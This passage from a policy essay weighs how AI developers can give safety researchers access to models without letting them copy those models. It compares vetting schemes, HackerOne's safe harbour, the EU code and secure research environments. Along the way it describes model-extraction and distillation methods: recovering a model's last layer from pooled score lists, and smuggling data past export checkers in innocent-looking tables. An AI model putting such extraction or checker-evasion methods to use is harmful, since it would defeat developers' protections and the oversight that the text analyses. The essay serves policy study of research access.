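The scheme is weaker against a copier who registers. None of the checks in the second step covers whether anyone will train a model on the answers. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used OpenAI's answers to improve Qwen would probably have passed, because they had a real project at a real university. Longpre and colleagues designed the checks mainly for researchers who make models produce harmful content, and the checks suit that purpose. They acknowledge that companies will also want to protect their intellectual property and that this conflicts with giving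 more researchers access, but they leave the problem to future work.

A company could also ask applicants how many queries they plan to make, whether they will train a student model, and where the university will keep the answers. It could then check the query logs against the registered plan. Comparing an account with ordinary customers will flag most safety tests, whereas a study registered for 5,000 queries that reaches 50,000 gives the company a specific reason to ask questions. Someone who intends to copy the model could still avoid this check by registering 50,000 queries from the start.

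Registration might also make false accounts better evidence of abuse. Cohen writes in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that bans sometimes force researchers to open new accounts or use proxy servers to continue their work. If honest researchers had a reliable way to keep their accounts, fewer would need false ones, and a larger share of the remaining false accounts would belong to copiers or criminals.

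### Letting universities do the vetting

Longpre and colleagues also propose letting companies hand the vetting to universities, government bodies or nonprofits. Each would get its own API keys, approve its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has tried something similar with social media data, using the University of Michigan as the intermediary. For AI, Longpre and colleagues suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme through which developers already give researchers free credits.

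A university with 40 projects sharing one set of keys has a strong incentive to be careful, because if one project copies the model, the other 39 could lose access. It also knows its staff better than Anthropic does. But universities have commercial interests, such as spin-off companies and partnerships with AI developers, so a department might approve a study because it would produce a useful student model.

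Few companies have adopted anything like this. When Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers in early 2024, only three had an appeals process: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. OpenAI had widened its legal safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of their paper, but the safe harbour's scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's follow-up brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), repeated the finding that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection.

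Voluntary adoption may not go much further. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that several companies have indicated they will not change their policies until the government makes them. The same memo says that safety testing creates no additional safety risks, because foreign adversaries will find a model's flaws anyway. The argument is reasonable for flaws but doesn't apply to copying. An adversary who distils a model wants its abilities, and protected accounts could make those easier to get.

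### HackerOne's promise and the EU code

HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes for other firms, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. A firm that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on its own AI systems, and to exempt that research from terms of service that would restrict it. Adoption is optional, and the launch announcement names no firm that had adopted it (HackerOne, 2026).

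Unlike the copyright exemptions, HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* deals with copying directly. Its examples of conduct that may not count as good faith include copying an AI system, by training a model or by other means, to build a rival to it. The Toronto university could therefore train a student model to study which traits it inherits, as long as the university didn't turn that model into a rival product. A firm like xAI that used the safe harbour to build a competing chatbot would probably lose its protection, and the model's owner could sue for breach of contract as before.

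The examples still depend on purpose. HackerOne says that an organisation should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne says they should look to best practices and standards. That may work for a dispute over how a researcher reported a flaw, but AI companies have no settled practice on how much training data a safety study needs. HackerOne also does not say who would settle a dispute. Its statement does not explicitly promise to keep accounts open, although an exemption from the terms of service might have that effect.

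The European Union instead offers developers of general-purpose AI a voluntary code of practice for meeting their duties under its AI Act. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The drafters expected about 5 to 15 such developers.

Under the code's measure on monitoring released models, a developer gives an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. The evaluators also get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, both versions' chains of thought. The developer doesn't have to do this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed certain tests.

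This access is generous, and it would give an evaluator who wanted to copy a model excellent material. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of using deception to extract Claude's chain of thought, and a version without safeguards would provide answers that Fable's protections withheld from Zhipu.

The developer may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for their testing or for publishing the results, provided that they:

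- do not deliberately disrupt the service;
- do not deliberately misuse users' confidential data;
- do not deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the developer's published disclosure procedure.

None of these conditions mentions training a model on the answers. The measure's only restriction on training is that developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. A developer could probably still sue an evaluator who built a product from the answers, since that is neither testing nor publication. The developer could also prohibit such training in its contract with the evaluator. But the code relies mostly on the choice of evaluators to prevent copying. Developers publish their own selection criteria, and they can set stricter criteria and require tighter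 security for the more sensitive versions.

| | Longpre and colleagues' proposal | HackerOne's safe harbour | EU code's monitoring measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | For account protection, registered researchers at recognised institutions | Anyone doing good-faith research on an adopting firm's AI system | Outside evaluators the developer selects under published criteria |
| Account bans | Review before suspension and an appeal afterwards | No explicit promise | No technical retaliation for testing or publishing |
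| Training on the answers | No specific rule | May lose protection if the aim is a competing product | Not among the five conditions |
| Publishing a flaw | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | No fixed period | Developer can delay it for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |

The best protection against copying would probably combine the EU code's access with HackerOne's rule on competing products. But neither would let the developer see what evaluators do with the model's answers on their own computers.

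### Keeping the answers inside

The code allows developers to provide access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by releasing the weights. These channels differ in how much a researcher can take away.

Many researchers need more than the answers an ordinary API gives. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers often want the model's internal scores for each possible next word, the version from before safety training, and a copy that doesn't change during a study. A dedicated research interface could provide all of these and log every request.

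The scores need particular care because an attacker with about as many full score lists as the model's width, *h*, could use Carlini and colleagues' method to extract the last layer. If *h* is 8,192 and the interface gives each study at most 4,000 full lists, no single study can recover the whole layer or even learn *h*, but three studies that pooled their lists could do both. The provider would therefore have to count the lists across studies or return only the result of a calculation on the scores.

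A research interface doesn't prevent distillation, because researchers can still take the model's answers away. To prevent this, a developer could let researchers work inside a secure environment on its own machines. They would bring in their prompts and programs, run them against the model or its weights, and take out only results that someone had checked.

A limit on the size of those results would protect the weights better than the answers. If researchers could take out ten megabytes at a time, they would need 300,000 exports to remove a three-terabyte model. But one export could hold about 3,300 answers of 500 words each, slightly more than the 3,000 examples Khilar used to improve a small student model. To protect the answers too, the checker would have to release scores and statistics but withhold nearly all of the text. That would suit a safety institute that wanted a failure rate,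 but it would be useless to the firm that wanted 50,000 corrected pieces of code.

The secure environment would also allow research that is impossible from outside. For example, a visiting team could train one copy of Claude on another copy's answers, measure which hidden traits the trained copy had inherited, and leave both copies in the environment. Other scientists could repeat the experiment there without anyone sending them the trained copy.

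Some tests don't work in a secure environment. A researcher who suspects that a company gives known testers a better-behaved model has to test without being recognised. A company could also, deliberately or by mistake, put a different version in the secure environment from the one its customers use. Researchers could check for this by sending the same prompts through ordinary accounts and comparing the answers, but then some of the model's answers would be outside the secure environment.

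Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could see models before release, how staff use them and how the companies train them. If they could also see training data, they might notice when one developer had trained on the outputs of another's models. That is the hardest thing for a court to establish in a case like xAI's, where the evidence is on the accused company's own computers.

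Evaluators take some of what they learn with them when they leave. Google employees learned the width of an OpenAI model during an approved study, and an embedded evaluator might learn far more valuable things about how a company trains its models. Confidentiality agreements and limits on later jobs would reduce the risk of that knowledge spreading, but if they were too broad, they could also keep the evaluator from telling the public about a danger.

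| Arrangement | Tests it permits | Tests it rules out or weakens | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered account on the ordinary API | Most tests of behaviour | Tests that need the scores or weights; tests in secret | All the answers |
| Research interface | Tests that need scores or versions with fewer safeguards | Direct study of the weights; tests in secret | The answers, and parts of the model if limits on scores are too loose |
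| Secure environment | Study of the weights; training and testing copies | Tests in secret; checks of the live service | Approved results and what researchers remember |
| Embedded evaluators | Tests before release; checks of training and internal use, if their terms allow | Tests the company doesn't know about | What the evaluators remember, and anything they report |

### How vetting fails

People who vet applicants usually check credentials, and criminals can have real ones. A scheme that accepted past bug bounties as proof of good character might have let in the suspected ShinyHunters extortionist, who claimed to have earned two. People have already used security research programmes to open fraudulent accounts with Anthropic.

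Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish what they may do with a model. Anthropic knew who OpenAI was, but the two companies still had a dispute in 2025 over OpenAI's use of Claude. A written plan stating whether OpenAI could compare Claude with an unreleased model would have prevented part of that dispute.

Vetted organisations can also become targets for theft. Under the EU code, a small evaluation firm might hold thousands of chains of thought from a model version with few safeguards. A foreign intelligence service that couldn't break into Google might try the firm instead. Honest staff wouldn't prevent a break-in, so a developer has good reason to keep the most sensitive material on its own machines even when it trusts the evaluator.

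A secure environment can also fail if a checker misses data hidden in an innocent-looking table or a visitor finds a flaw in the system. But the visitor would have to break the environment's rules to take the model's answers out, whereas a researcher with an ordinary account already has them and breaks no rule until somebody trains a product on them.

### Who chooses the testers

The main objection to vetting is that developers will choose people unlikely to embarrass them. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get into the company's access programme, and that people without such contacts may never hear back. They attribute this partly to understaffed programmes with a backlog of applications. Their evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues, a sample they call imperfect, so it doesn't prove that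 companies deliberately kept critics out.

A developer has a conflict of interest when it pays for an evaluation, picks the evaluator and can decline to invite the same evaluator next year. This gives it considerable influence even if it never asks for a favourable result. The EU code reduces the problem by requiring developers to publish their selection criteria, but developers still write and apply those criteria.

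One answer is to let someone other than the developer choose who gets access. Longpre and colleagues want independent reviewers to assess research proposals, and want companies to promise not to refuse a project because it might harm their interests. The think tank that published Klyman and colleagues' memo has since proposed an independent clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits neutrally. A developer would have some protection against copiers, since the clearinghouse could exclude its competitors, but the developer couldn't exclude a professor who had criticised it.

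Independent vetters often prefer well-known institutions. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* notes that NIST's draft guidance suggests giving "verified organizations and developers" early access to models that can find software flaws. A New York bill would require large developers to hire outside verifiers, whom the state would accredit from 2029. These verifiers would check the developers' compliance rather than grant access, but disclose.io worries that accreditation could become the only way to get it. It asks developers to write down what "vetted" means so that someone without an institution can qualify.

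A nonprofit could sponsor an independent tester. For example, EleutherAI, a research group that Longpre and colleagues name as a possible partner, could approve the tester's plan and let them use its API keys. The tester could also work in a secure environment, where misjudging their character would do less damage. A developer can set looser admission rules if testers can't copy the model's answers out of that environment.

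Vetting is also slow. When staff at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, safety filters on commercial models blocked their first attempts to analyse it, so they used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. A 30-day appeal would not have helped them. Security teams could register before they need access, but that wouldn't help someone who unexpectedly finds a dangerous flaw and wants to confirm it the same afternoon.

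Vetting works better as an addition to a legal exemption than as a replacement. The exemption would let anyone test a model's behaviour through an ordinary account under their own name, provided they didn't train a competing product on the answers. People would need approval only if they wanted the weights, a version with fewer safeguards or protection from automatic bans. A critic whom every programme had rejected could still test models through an ordinary account without fear of a lawsuit, though the company could close the account.

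Screening by country would be the simplest way to keep out the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, but it would also exclude researchers in China who study the same dangers as their American colleagues. Longpre and colleagues would include major international universities among the recognised institutions, but they do not say how to treat a university in a country whose government can demand its data. Those who worry about a foreign military reply that an honest researcher in Shanghai may be unable to refuse such a demand.

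A secure environment narrows that disagreement. The researcher could submit a test for the developer or an independent body to run, and receive only the failure rates. The government in Beijing could demand those failure rates but would not get answers to train a model on. Some results could still be sensitive, for instance if they showed which attacks get past the safeguards. The developer would have to withhold those until it had fixed the flaw, or decline to run that part of the test.
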